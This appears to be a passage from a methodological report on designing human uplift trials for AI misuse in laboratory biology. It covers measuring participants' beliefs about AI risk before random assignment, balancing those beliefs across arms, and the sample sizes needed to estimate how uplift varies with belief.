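Hong and colleagues collected their first survey, which they call a baseline survey, at session 5. By then, participants had known their arm since before session 1 and had spent up to 16 hours in the laboratory. The survey's questions on AI's helpfulness covered confidence of success, speed and the number of attempts needed.

The two arms' opinions of AI's helpfulness moved in opposite directions between the "baseline" survey and week 8, and they could have begun to do so in the first week. In the "baseline" survey, control participants rated the usefulness of language models at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and participants in the AI arm rated it at 3.8. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also be an early effect of having the AI or being denied it, and the survey results are consistent with either. Five of the 153 participants have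 no recorded answers, and at least two people had already withdrawn, so the survey also missed some of the earliest dropouts.

Treating beliefs measured after assignment as baseline characteristics can create a false pattern. Suppose that 20% of control participants and 30% of the AI arm succeed, and that the uplift is 10 percentage points whatever participants believed beforehand. A week into the trial, researchers ask whether AI is helpful for this work. In the AI arm, participants who are doing well tend to say yes because they credit the AI, while in the control arm, those who are doing badly tend to say yes because they blame its absence.

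| Answer after one week | Control arm: successes | AI arm: successes | Apparent uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI is helpful" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 |
| "AI is not helpful" | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | −10 |
| Everyone | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 |

Participants' answers reflect how their work was going, and did so differently in the two arms, which makes AI appear to help believers enormously and harm sceptics. A balance check would not reveal the problem, because half of each arm said yes. Comparing people who gave the same answer breaks the random assignment, because believers in the AI arm and believers in the control arm are different kinds of people. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) found that this mistake was common in experimental political science.

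Measuring something after assignment is a bigger problem when the assigned arm could easily change the answer. Hong and colleagues gave a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the study, and eight weeks with or without a chatbot probably had little effect on reasoning ability, though 26 people still had no score. Opinions about AI are far easier to change. Asking about them at the end is still worthwhile to record how the trial affected people's views, but those answers cannot replace ones given before assignment.

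The Active Site trial had a natural point to ask participants about their beliefs, after the language-model training and before they were assigned to groups. Their answers would have captured the expectations they took into the trial, including any the training had raised.

### Whether asking first changes the result

The objection to asking early is that the questions may change participants' beliefs or how hard they try. A novice who joined for the laboratory experience may not think about bioweapons until someone asks how likely they are. A participant who writes down that she would fail without AI may give up more easily if she is assigned to work without it.

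Political scientists have debated this trade-off for their own experiments. In *Studying Identities with Experiments*, Klar, Leeper and Robison (2020) argue that asking about a person's identity can bring it to mind and so change how they respond to whatever comes next. But in *No Evidence that Measuring Moderators Alters Treatment Effects*, Sheagley and Clifford varied when they asked such questions in a series of survey experiments and found no evidence that asking them changed the treatment effects. ("Moderator" is the field's term for an effect modifier.) Mummolo and Peterson found that participants behaved much the same even when told the researchers' hypothesis, which also suggests that a hint in a questionnaire would do little.

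All these experiments took place in surveys, where the outcome is measured within minutes of the questions. Priming should be strongest in that setting, and in an eight-week trial most people will have forgotten the questionnaire by the second week. But a laboratory participant who guesses the study's purpose has eight weeks to act on the guess, far longer than a survey respondent has. The evidence favours asking about beliefs first, but it doesn't settle whether long trials should do so.

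Questions asked before assignment may prime participants, but both arms receive them, so they bias the uplift estimate only if participants' reactions to them depend on their arm. Answers collected after assignment can be distorted differently in each arm, and later analysis can't reliably correct them. Researchers should therefore ask before assignment, accepting the risk of priming and trying to reduce it.

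Researchers can ask about beliefs in a separate survey a week or two before the trial, perhaps as part of screening. The questions are then less fresh in participants' minds when they start work, and participants answer before they can be disappointed by their assigned arm. The researchers still have to tell participants at consent that they will link the two sets of answers. A longer gap is riskier because opinions change. When Parry and colleagues repeated their survey after three months, 35 of the 65 people who replied gave a different outbreak forecast. They had learnt the trial's result in the meantime, so this isn't a measure of ordinary drift, but a widely reported AI incident could have a similar effect.

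Filler items are another remedy. If participants rate the danger of AI alongside that of nuclear power, air travel and gene editing, the AI question stands out less. The extra ratings also help identify people who think everything is dangerous. Hong and colleagues' survey already had scales for self-efficacy and perfectionism, which would have served as filler if they had asked about AI risk. However, filler items make a survey longer, and tired participants answer carelessly.

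Asking only a random half of the participants about their beliefs is, in principle, the cleanest way to test whether the questions themselves change the uplift. If the uplift is the same in both halves, the questions did not affect it. But the margin of error on that comparison is twice the margin on the overall uplift. In a trial the size of Active Site's, with success rates of 20% and 30%, it would be about 27 percentage points either way, so the test could detect only an implausibly large effect. Even with 1,500 participants, it would be about 9 points. The researchers would also lose half of their data on beliefs. This method makes sense for large online trials and for experiments on questionnaires themselves. A laboratory trial should ask everyone, some days before random assignment, and include a few filler questions.

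### When experts answer strategically

An undergraduate who says she has no preference about the result is probably telling the truth, but an expert who has spent years arguing about AI and biosecurity may not be. An expert who hopes for a large uplift could claim to expect a small one, so that a large result would look more surprising and her own part in it less suspicious. She could also deny having a preference because she fears the researchers will exclude her.

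Researchers encourage that denial if they use the questionnaire to decide who may take part. Exclusions should depend on facts that anyone can check, such as a record of public campaigning. The answers can then go to an independent statistician, who keeps them from everyone else until scoring is finished. Active Site handled its random assignments in a similar way. These steps give participants less reason to lie and stop staff from treating a known sceptic differently.

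Many experts have published forecasts, signed open letters or testified to legislators, and these public statements could be used to check their questionnaire answers. Two people who know neither the participants' arms nor their scores could read each expert's statements from before recruitment began and classify them as worried, sceptical or mixed. Experts cannot change these earlier statements to suit the trial. A large mismatch between the statements and the questionnaire would suggest that one of them is unreliable, though the expert may instead have changed her mind.

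A participant who has said nothing about AI risk isn't necessarily neutral, and an official who has spoken about it may have been stating her employer's view. Statements about risk also seldom include a forecast for a particular laboratory task, so they are poor evidence of how much uplift a participant expects.

Coding participants' public statements poses a considerable privacy risk because it connects a real name with a person's opinions and, eventually, with her performance. Active Site's participants worked under pseudonyms, but removing the name may not protect a participant in a small field. The Forecasting Research Institute drew its experts partly from major AI-biosecurity workshops and specialist think tanks, where people know one another's views. In a trial with 20 such experts, a reference in the results to "the one sceptical virologist in the AI arm" would identify her to most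 of her colleagues. Researchers who use public statements should ask for specific consent, have someone outside the team do the coding, keep only the broad category and publish no results for very small groups. For students recruited through a general advertisement, searching their social media would be intrusive and would probably reveal little.

### A draft questionnaire

The six questions below were invented as a starting point for a trial on laboratory biology, and nobody has validated them. Participants would answer them after consent and any training, but before being assigned to a group.

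| Question | Answers | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How likely is it that AI will contribute to an event that kills at least 100,000 people in the next ten years? | Less than 1 in 100,000; then tenfold steps up to more than 1 in 10; no idea | Risk belief, general |
| 2. How does the availability of AI change the chance that people will cause a disease outbreak of that size? | Lowers it; no change; up to doubles it; multiplies it by 2 to 10; by more than 10; no idea | Risk belief, for this kind of misuse |
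| 3. Of 100 people with your experience, how many would complete the study's main task without AI? How many with AI? | Two numbers from 0 to 100 | Expected uplift, for others |
| 4. How likely are *you* to complete it if you are assigned to work without AI? And with AI? | Two percentages | Expected uplift, for oneself |
| 5. People hope for different results from studies like this one. Which would you prefer? | AI helps a lot; AI helps a little; AI makes no difference; AI makes people do worse; no preference | Stake, direction |
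| 6. How much would it matter to you, personally or professionally, if the study found the opposite? | 0 (not at all) to 10 (a great deal); does not apply | Stake, strength |

The order of the questions could affect the answers. Questions 3 and 4 should probably come first, among questions about laboratory experience, so that participants forecast the task before anyone mentions mass deaths. Filler items about other technologies should surround questions 1 and 2. Without the "no idea" option, people who are guessing may pick a middle answer, which on this scale is a definite opinion.

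The questionnaire does not cover participants' skill with AI. Skilled users may expect AI to help them more, so researchers should measure skill separately at recruitment, as Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested.

Testing the draft questions would not take long. Researchers could ask a dozen people to think aloud as they answer, to check whether they understand question 2 as intended. A larger group could answer twice, two weeks apart, to check whether the answers are stable. Answers should also differ between groups whose views are already known, such as members of organisations that campaign about AI risk and engineers who have publicly called the danger exaggerated. If answers to questions 2 and 3 were almost perfectly correlated in such a sample, participants would not be distinguishing danger from usefulness, and the wording would have to change before any trial relied on it.

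## Balancing beliefs across the arms

Researchers who ask participants about their beliefs before the trial can use the answers to balance those beliefs across the two arms. Random assignment balances them only on average, so the arms of a small trial can still differ widely.

If belief is measured in standard deviations and each arm has *n* independent participants, the typical gap between the arms' average beliefs (strictly, its standard deviation) is

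typical gap = √(2 ÷ *n*)

| Participants per arm | Typical gap in average belief | Chance of a gap above half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.58 | 39% |
| 12 | 0.41 | 22% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 8% |
| 76 | 0.16 | 0.2% |

The last row is about the size of the Active Site trial. Teams follow the same formula, with *n* as the number of teams.

How much a gap matters depends on how strongly belief affects performance. Suppose that each standard deviation of extra worry raises a participant's chance of success by 5 percentage points in both arms. If the AI arm is half a standard deviation more worried than the control arm, this difference in worry will make the measured uplift 2.5 points too high.

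In a trial with 12 people per arm and success rates of 20% and 30%, the margin of error from chance is about 34 percentage points either way. That margin already includes the 2.5 points from a chance imbalance in beliefs, and balancing beliefs perfectly would hardly narrow it. *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (Morgan and Rubin, 2012) shows that balancing a characteristic can reduce the variance of the estimate by no more than the share of the variation in outcomes it explains. In this example, belief explains little more than 1%. If half the participants had laboratory training and succeeded 40% of the time, while the rest succeeded 10% of the time, training would explain 12%. Researchers should therefore balance expertise first.

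The better reason to balance belief is credibility. If most of the worried participants are in the AI arm, anyone who dislikes the result can easily dismiss it. A statistical correction may not satisfy them. Ivers, Halperin and colleagues (2012), in *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, warn that readers may trust adjusted results less, especially when they differ greatly from the unadjusted ones.

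### Dividing 24 experts between two arms

Suppose researchers recruit 24 biosecurity experts, of whom 14 are worried about AI risk and 10 are sceptical. If the researchers draw 12 names at random for the AI arm, there is a 21% chance that one arm will get at least 9 of the 14 worried experts.

*Stratified randomisation* prevents this. The researchers sort the experts into groups, called strata, and randomise separately within each one.

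| Stratum | Experts | AI arm | Control arm | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, laboratory-trained | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Worried, not laboratory-trained | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sceptical, laboratory-trained | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sceptical, not laboratory-trained | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each stratum has an odd number of people, so one person in each is left over. Of these four, the researchers can pair the worried laboratory-trained expert with the sceptic who has no such training, pair the other two, and flip one coin to decide which pair joins the AI arm. Every expert still has an even chance of either arm, and each arm gets 7 worried and 5 sceptical experts, with 6 of the 12 laboratory-trained. Flipping a separate coin for each of the four would carry a one in eight chance of arms of 14 and 10.

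Adding more strata soon defeats the purpose of stratifying. Ivers and colleagues, who reviewed methods for trials that randomise whole groups such as hospitals or schools, cite simulations in which stratification became ineffective as the number of strata approached half the number of units. They also cite advice to keep the number of strata below a quarter of the number of units, which for 24 experts means at most five. Three levels of belief, two of expertise and two of skill with AI would make 12 strata, averaging two people each. If eight of those strata held an odd number of people, each of the eight would have one person left over after the others were split evenly. Assigning those eight people by separate coin flips would have a 29% chance of splitting the arms 14 to 10 or more unevenly. With 24 strata of one person each, stratified randomisation would be the same as flipping a coin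 for each person.

Stratification also works when participants enrol gradually. The researchers prepare a list of places for each stratum in short blocks, for example two AI places and two control places in random order, so that the arms stay close in size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends blocks within strata for trials of fewer than 500 people. It recommends measuring AI literacy and expertise in the subject for stratification, and lists attitudes only among the other data to collect beforehand. The strategies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees reported included stratifying on previous experience with AI.

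### Pairs, minimisation and repeated draws

In a *matched-pairs* design, the researchers pair the two most similar experts, then the next two, and so on, and flip a coin within each pair to decide who goes in which arm. This can balance several characteristics at once if good matches exist. Ivers and colleagues describe a trial with ten matched pairs in which the arms still differed greatly on an important measure, and the adjusted and unadjusted results conflicted.

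Drop-out is the other weakness of pairs. If three of the 24 experts leave, each from a different pair, the researchers lose three pairs and have only 18 people to compare. Counting people who leave as failures, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids this loss because every pair still has two results.

*Minimisation*, which Pocock and Simon developed in the 1970s, is for trials in which people enrol one at a time. A computer program works out which assignment of each new participant would leave the two arms more alike. Suppose the AI arm has 4 worried experts and 3 laboratory-trained ones, the control arm has 2 and 3, and the next expert is both worried and laboratory-trained.

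| If the newcomer joins | Worried, AI against control | Laboratory-trained, AI against control | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI arm | 5 against 2 | 4 against 3 | 4 |
| The control arm | 4 against 3 | 3 against 4 | 2 |

The program therefore favours the control arm. If it always chose the favoured arm, a recruiter who knew the candidates' views could predict the next assignment and decide whom to enrol accordingly. This risk is serious in a small field where everyone knows who the sceptics are. *An Easily Accessible Web-Based Minimization Random Allocation System for Clinical Trials* suggests choosing the favoured arm with a lower probability, such as two-thirds. McPherson, Campbell and Elbourne (2013), in *Investigating the relationship between predictability and imbalance in minimisation*, found in simulations that lowering this probability had relatively little effect on the overall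 balance between arms.

After minimisation, the analysis should include every characteristic that the program balanced. *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, a survey of UK practice, found that almost a quarter of those using minimisation in 2003 never included these characteristics, because they thought successful balancing made it unnecessary. By 2011 nobody gave that answer. The survey cites a simulation of a small trial in which leaving the characteristics out distorted the significance level and the power. Chen and Lee (2011), in *Two-Way Minimization*, tested a variant of minimisation for very small trials and found correct error rates when the analysis included the balanced characteristics.

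If researchers have the full list of participants before they start, they can also use *rerandomisation*, which means discarding badly balanced allocations. In Morgan and Rubin's procedure, the researchers first choose a measure of imbalance and a limit. They then draw allocations at random until one is within the limit, and use that one. The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which combines the gaps between the arms on several characteristics into one number. It allows for correlations between those characteristics, so that two nearly identical questions about AI risk do not count double. The limit must treat the two arms alike, so that any allocation that passes would also pass with the arms swapped.

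There are about 2.7 million ways to divide 24 people into two arms of 12. If the researchers keep only the 10% that best balance risk belief and one other characteristic, Morgan and Rubin's formula implies a typical gap in belief of about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 without a balance limit. Keeping only the best 1% would reduce the gap to about 0.03. With the assumed effect of 5 points per standard deviation, the stricter limit would reduce the typical error from this gap in the uplift estimate by about 0.3 points, which is hardly worth pursuing.

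A strict limit can also leave too few allocations for the analysis, which should be a *randomisation test*. The researchers assume that the AI made no difference to anyone, so every participant would have had the same result in either arm. They then redraw the allocation thousands of times, with the same limit, and calculate the uplift each redraw would have shown. If 2% of redraws give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02. Ordinary formulas don't account for the discarded draws, so they tend to give confidence intervals that are too wide. Morgan and Rubin advise care when fewer than about 1,000 allocations are acceptable. Twelve people can form two equal arms in only 924 ways, so a trial that small falls below this number even without a limit.

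| Method | Trials it suits | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified randomisation | More than four participants per stratum on average | Compare the arms within each stratum, then combine |
| Matched pairs | Small trials with everyone recruited in advance and little drop-out | Compare the two members of each pair |
| Minimisation | Gradual enrolment and several characteristics, with most benefit below about 1,000 participants | Regression that includes every balanced characteristic |
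| Rerandomisation | Everyone recruited in advance; at least 16 people if researchers keep 10% of draws, or 20 if they keep 1% | Randomisation test with the same limit |

Morgan and Rubin recommend stratifying on the most important characteristics and then rerandomising to balance the rest. This would work for the 24 experts. The four strata, with the leftover experts paired as described, allow 264,600 allocations. The researchers could keep the 1% that best balance expected uplift and skill with AI, which would leave about 2,600 for the test.

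### Teams of mixed or uniform belief

Some uplift studies, such as RAND's, randomise teams instead of individuals. The members of a team share one result, so the number of teams matters more than the number of people. Suppose the 24 experts form eight teams of three, with four teams in each arm. That is the minimum per arm that Ivers and colleagues report as recommended for valid statistics.

If everyone in a team holds the same view, the typical gap in belief between the arms is √(2 ÷ 4), or 0.71 standard deviations. If people join teams at random, the gap is 0.41, the same as when 24 individuals are assigned separately. If the researchers give every team nearly the same mix of views, the gap is close to zero however the teams are assigned to arms.

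Teams that mix beliefs about AI risk may also limit how much participants steer the result. If a worried expert made less effort in the control arm, a sceptical teammate might still work hard to show what people can do without AI. But a confident member could persuade the others, and researchers could not tell from the team's result whose beliefs had influenced it. These are guesses about how groups behave, not findings from uplift trials.

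Teams whose members share the same beliefs about AI risk are more useful for learning how uplift varies with belief, but eight teams are far too few. If four teams are worried and four are sceptical, and each arm gets two of each, there are only 36 possible allocations. Even if every AI team did better than every control team, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2 ÷ 36, or 5.6%. Mixed teams are the better choice for most misuse trials, unless the people the trial is concerned with would work in like-minded groups.

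### When each person works in both arms

In a *crossover design*, each participant does some tasks with AI and some without, as ten people in the Scale AI study did. This balances stable beliefs and ability perfectly because the same people are in both arms.

The drawback of putting each participant in both arms is that they experience the comparison directly. A control participant in an ordinary trial may not think much about the AI arm, but someone who had a chatbot yesterday and has none today will almost certainly realize what the researchers are studying. She can also influence the results of both arms. So although this design balances participants' beliefs best, it may also make it easiest for them to act on those beliefs.

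Beliefs and skills can also change between tasks. Suppose participants succeed on 20% of tasks without AI and 30% with it. Half of them start with AI, learn from its answers, and then succeed on 26% of their tasks without it. The average without AI becomes 23%, and the measured uplift shrinks from 10 points to 7. A participant misled by the chatbot on the first task may distrust it on the next, so her answers to the initial questionnaire would no longer describe her beliefs.

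Researchers should randomise the order in which each person works with and without AI, and analyse the difference within each person, allowing for practice. They can also compare the arms using only each person's first task, before anyone has worked in both. A much larger uplift in the full data would suggest that people had reacted to the contrast between the arms, though a small trial could not measure the gap between the two estimates precisely. Crossover suits sets of similar written questions better than an eight-week laboratory course, because people who learn a technique in one arm still know it when they switch to the other.

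### Adjusting for belief afterwards

Instead of balancing beliefs in advance, researchers can correct for the gap when they analyse the results. A regression estimates how much performance changes with belief, and in its simplest form the correction is

adjusted uplift = measured uplift − (effect of belief × gap in belief between the arms)

If the measured uplift is 12 points, each standard deviation of worry adds 5 points to a participant's score, and the AI arm is on average half a standard deviation more worried than the control arm, the adjusted uplift is 12 − 5 × 0.5 = 9.5 points.

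In large trials, adjusting for beliefs in the analysis works about as well as balancing them across the arms. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (Ribeiro Junior and Branson, 2025) reviews theory showing that rerandomisation adds no precision in large samples if the analysis adjusts for the same characteristics. In the paper's simulations, rerandomisation added almost no precision to ordinary regression even with 100 participants, although it did help a more flexible machine-learning method at the smaller sample sizes. The simulations did not include trials of fewer than 100 people, so they are a weak guide for a study of 24 experts.

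The effect of belief is hard to estimate in such a small trial. With 24 participants, an estimate of 5 points per standard deviation would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the correction could easily go in the wrong direction. A formula that Morgan and Rubin cite implies that adjusting for one characteristic improves precision, on average, only if it explains more than about 4% of the variation in outcomes in a trial of 24 people, or about 0.7% in a trial of 153. A belief that explained just over 1% would be worth adjusting for in a trial the size of Active Site's, but adjusting for it in the expert trial would make the estimate slightly less precise.

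Balancing in advance also limits analysts' freedom to choose a convenient result. With six questions about belief, an analyst could include any of 64 combinations in a regression, and one who wanted AI to look dangerous could try them all. If the arms are closely balanced on all six answers, the 64 estimates will be similar. Ribeiro Junior and Branson found in simulations that rerandomisation brought estimates from different methods closer together, most clearly when the characteristics were strongly related to the outcome. Researchers who can do both should balance the arms and then adjust for a short list of characteristics registered before the trial.

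### Why significance tests of balance mislead

Many trial reports include a table of participants' characteristics, with a p-value for each difference between the arms. If the assignment was random, all of these differences are due to chance, so there is no need to test whether they are. A very small p-value can still be a sign that someone tampered with the assignment or that the software failed.

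The p-value is also a poor guide to how much a difference in belief matters. With 12 people per arm, a difference has to exceed about 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A difference of 0.7 would not be significant, yet it would shift the uplift by 3.5 points, given the assumed effect of 5 points per standard deviation. With 750 people per arm, a difference of just over 0.1 is significant, although it shifts the uplift by only about half a point.

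Morgan and Rubin calculate that when researchers test ten independent characteristics at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will differ significantly between the arms by chance. If researchers then adjust only for the characteristics that differ significantly, they may correct for an irrelevant difference and miss a smaller difference in a characteristic that strongly affects performance. It is more informative to report the average belief in each arm, the gap in standard deviations, and how much such a gap could plausibly shift uplift.

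### What balance cannot correct

Stratification, pairing, minimisation and rerandomisation only determine which arm each participant joins, so they cannot correct for beliefs that change effort differently in the two arms. In the earlier three-group example, the mostly alarmed sample produced an uplift of 14.6 points instead of 10, even though beliefs were balanced across the arms.

The adjustment formula cannot help either, because it multiplies the effect of belief by the gap in belief between the arms, which is zero when the arms are balanced. A regression with an interaction term can estimate a separate effect of belief in each arm, but that would show only that uplift varies with belief, not that anyone was steering the results.

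## Estimating how uplift varies with belief

To find out whether uplift is larger among worried participants than among sceptical ones, researchers can fit a regression with an interaction term:

outcome = *a* + *t* × arm + *b* × belief + *g* × (arm × belief)

"Arm" is 1 for the AI arm and 0 for the control arm. "Belief" is a participant's questionnaire score from before assignment, centred by subtracting the average score so that someone with average beliefs scores 0.

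| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Performance in the control arm of a participant with average belief |
| *t* | Uplift for a participant with average belief |
| *b* | Change in control-arm performance for each extra unit of belief |
| *g* | Change in uplift for each extra unit of belief |

As an example, consider the earlier three-group trial with a sample that is 40% alarmed, 20% neutral and 40% sceptical. Alarmed participants are coded as 1, neutral ones as 0 and sceptics as −1. In the control arm, success falls by 4 points with each step towards alarm, so *b* is −4. In the AI arm, it rises by 5 points per step, so *g* is 5 − (−4) = 9. The average uplift, *t*, is 9.2 points. The fitted line gives uplifts of 18.2 points for the alarmed group, 9.2 for the neutral group and 0.2 for the sceptics, close to the true values of 18, 10 and 0.

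Centring is easy to forget, but without it *t* is the uplift for someone with a belief score of 0. If belief is measured from 1 to 5, nobody can have that score. Suppose uplift is 10 points for someone who scores 3, and grows by 4 points with each one-point increase in belief. The regression would then report *t* as −2, and a careless reader would conclude that AI made people perform worse. A reader's comment under *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a similar mistake in a published study of hospitals, which presented an effect found in small hospitals as a general one, although the same regression put the effect in large hospitals at about zero.

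### Yes-or-no outcomes, teams and repeated tasks

Many uplift trials record only whether each participant succeeded. Researchers can still use the regression above, with success as 1 and failure as 0, and read the coefficients as percentage points. For people with extreme beliefs, however, it may predict success rates below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by modelling the logarithm of the odds:

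log odds of success = *a* + *t* × arm + *b* × belief + *g* × (arm × belief)

Here AI multiplies the odds of success by a factor called the odds ratio, and each one-unit increase in belief multiplies that ratio by *e* to the power *g*.

Uplift can vary with belief in one version and be constant in the other. If AI doubles everyone's odds, a group that succeeds 10% of the time without it rises to 18%, and a group that succeeds 40% of the time rises to 57%. The logistic *g* is zero, but the first group gains 8 points and the second gains 17. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) warns for this reason that variation on absolute and relative scales needs separate interpretation. Researchers who use the logistic version should convert its predictions back to success rates with and without AI at a few levels of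 belief and report the differences, since a decision about releasing a model depends on how many more people succeed with it.

Teams need a further change. When the members of a team share one result, as in RAND's attack-planning study, "belief" becomes the team's average score. Giving every team the same mix of views, which helps protect the overall uplift, also makes *g* impossible to estimate, because the average score then hardly differs between teams. When members work together but produce separate results, the model needs an extra term for each team, since teammates' results tend to resemble one another:

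outcome = *a* + *t* × arm + *b* × belief + *g* × (arm × belief) + team effect

When participants do many tasks, the model can include a similar term for each person. Zhang and colleagues included participant and question effects when they compared features of written answers across arms. Collecting hundreds of answers from ten people makes the estimate of each person's uplift more precise, but it still leaves only ten people's beliefs to compare.

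### What else could explain the difference

A large *g* shows that uplift differs between people with different beliefs, but not that the beliefs cause the difference. For example, biosecurity specialists may be more worried about AI than programmers are, but they also know more biology, work for different employers and may have used chatbots less, and any of these could affect their uplift.

*A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2017) distinguishes an effect that merely differs across groups from one that would change if somebody altered the characteristic that defines those groups. Bansak calls the second *causal moderation* and illustrates it with an invented training programme for civil servants that works better in towns with more civil servants. That pattern is enough for a government to choose where to run the programme, but a government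 considering hiring more civil servants to make the programme work better needs to know whether staff numbers cause the difference.

The same problem arises in an uplift trial if uplift actually depends on laboratory training. Suppose AI adds 4 points for trained participants and 14 for untrained ones, whatever they believe, and that 80% of worried participants are trained, compared with 20% of sceptics.

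uplift among the worried = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6 points

uplift among sceptics = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 14 = 12 points

In this example, belief appears to halve the uplift even though it has no effect. Adding both training and arm × training to the regression removes the 6-point gap, because the interaction allows the uplift to depend on training. Adding training only as a control variable, as many researchers would, leaves the gap unchanged because training is equally common in both arms at each level of belief.

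Bansak recommends an equivalent procedure. Within each arm, researchers estimate how performance changes with belief among people who are otherwise alike, then subtract the control arm's estimate from the AI arm's. This requires random assignment and three other assumptions. The trial must not have changed anyone's belief score or other characteristics, which is another reason to ask about beliefs before assignment. Among otherwise similar people, belief must be unrelated to anything else that affects performance. Each group of similar people must also include both worried and sceptical participants. If all the worried participants were virologists and none of the sceptics were, for example, a regression could not separate the effect of worry from the effect of being a virologist.

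For a trial on laboratory biology, the interactions most worth adding are arm × expertise in the task, arm × previous use of AI, and arm × employer or recruitment channel. Each one increases the number of participants needed. In the example above, belief and training have a correlation of 0.6, so separating them takes about 1.6 times as many participants as estimating *g* alone. Researchers should leave out anything that happened after assignment, such as how many prompts a participant sent, because belief may have affected it.

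Even a well-adjusted *g* would not be enough to identify steering, because trust in the AI or an unmeasured trait could produce the same pattern. Experiments that randomly change what participants expect give more direct evidence.

### The cost in participants

Estimating a difference in uplift takes far more people than estimating the uplift. Take a trial with *N* participants, half in each arm, and half of each arm worried and half sceptical. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each group, the standard errors are

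for the uplift: √(σ² ÷ (*N*/2) + σ² ÷ (*N*/2)) = 2σ ÷ √*N*

for the difference in uplift: √(4 × σ² ÷ (*N*/4)) = 4σ ÷ √*N*

The difference in uplift has twice the standard error of the overall uplift because it compares four groups of *N*/4 people instead of two groups of *N*/2. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the overall uplift requires four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size requires sixteen times as many.

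A common target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a yes-or-no outcome and success rates near 50%, σ is about 0.5, as Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, note. In a trial of 153 people, the size of Active Site's, the smallest difference with 80% power is therefore

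2.8 × 4 × 0.5 ÷ √153 = 0.45, or 45 percentage points

Such a trial could be expected to detect a difference in uplift only if AI raised success by, say, 50 points among worried participants and 5 among sceptics.

The table uses success rates of about 20% without AI and 30% with it, which make σ about 0.43. The overall uplift is 10 points in every row, and detecting that uplift takes about 580 participants.

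| Uplift among the worried | Uplift among sceptics | Difference | Participants for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | 580 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 10 points | 2,300 |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | 9,300 |

The sample size needed therefore depends heavily on how uplift varies with belief. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives separate sample-size advice for effects that reverse, vanish or merely shrink. If sceptics gained nothing at all, a trial large enough to measure the uplift could also detect that. If beliefs changed the uplift only slightly, detecting the difference would require a trial about twice as large as any that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed.

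Follow-up trials have much the same problem. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, considers a study of 100 people that has found an effect in one group. A follow-up would need about 800 people to show, with the same power, that the effect is 70% smaller in another group. Pilot studies are a poor basis for these sample size calculations. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, researchers plan a trial around a pilot estimate of 4 points when the true effect is 1, so they recruit a sixteenth of the people they need. To detect an interaction half as large as the true effect, they would need roughly 250 times their planned sample.

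All these figures assume an even split, which real samples seldom have. In the notation of *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, the variance of the interaction is the sum of σ² ÷ *n* over the four groups, so the smallest group contributes most. If only 15 of 153 participants are sceptics, the 45 points become 76. Power also falls when participants' beliefs are all similar, because, as MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* points out, a narrower range of scores reduces it. Excluding people with a strong stake in the result therefore protects the estimate of overall uplift but makes it harder to learn what such people would have done.

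Researchers can gain a little statistical power by using the full belief score instead of dividing participants into worried and sceptical halves. If the scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median discards about a third of the information. A noisy questionnaire also reduces power, and if 30% of the variation in scores is random error, the trial needs about 1.4 times as many participants to compensate.

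Interaction estimates that reach significance in a small trial also tend to be much too large. According to the post on Gelman's blog, a study with 80% power for its main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large, and the estimates that reach significance average more than three times the true value. In the 580-person trial, if the true difference were 5 points, estimates that reached significance would average about 17. Researchers should report *g* with its confidence interval and expect the interval to be wide.

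### What the Active Site subgroup tests can rule out

The Active Site trial provides a real example, although it tested characteristics other than beliefs about AI. Hong and colleagues examined whether AI's effect varied with participants' previous experience and reasoning ability, and reported finding no such variation. They could test this only for the cell-culture task, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

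| Characteristic | Change in AI's odds ratio per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous experience with AI | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Previous experience of biology | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |

A value of 1 means that the characteristic made no difference. None of the tests was significant, but with this sample they had less than 80% power to detect even a change in uplift of 20 points per standard deviation.

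The tests could have missed a large difference in uplift, as converting the first row to success rates shows. Hong and colleagues also estimated how strongly AI experience predicted success within each arm. Applied to the overall success rates of 55.3% without AI and 68.8% with it, those estimates imply that participants one standard deviation below average in AI experience succeeded about 48% of the time without AI and 74% with it, an uplift of 26 percentage points. For participants one standard deviation above average, the rates were about 62% and 63%, an uplift of 1 point. If this pattern were real, it would be one of the most important findings in the trial, and it would run against what one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, that complete novices need months of practice before AI helps them much. The pattern could also easily be chance. The trial's data can't settle which it is,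 so the failure to identify a moderator doesn't show that none exists.

The P-value of 0.90 for reasoning ability is no more reassuring. The best estimate is that AI's odds ratio hardly changes with reasoning ability, but the interval is wide enough that the ratio could fall by more than half or more than double with each standard deviation.

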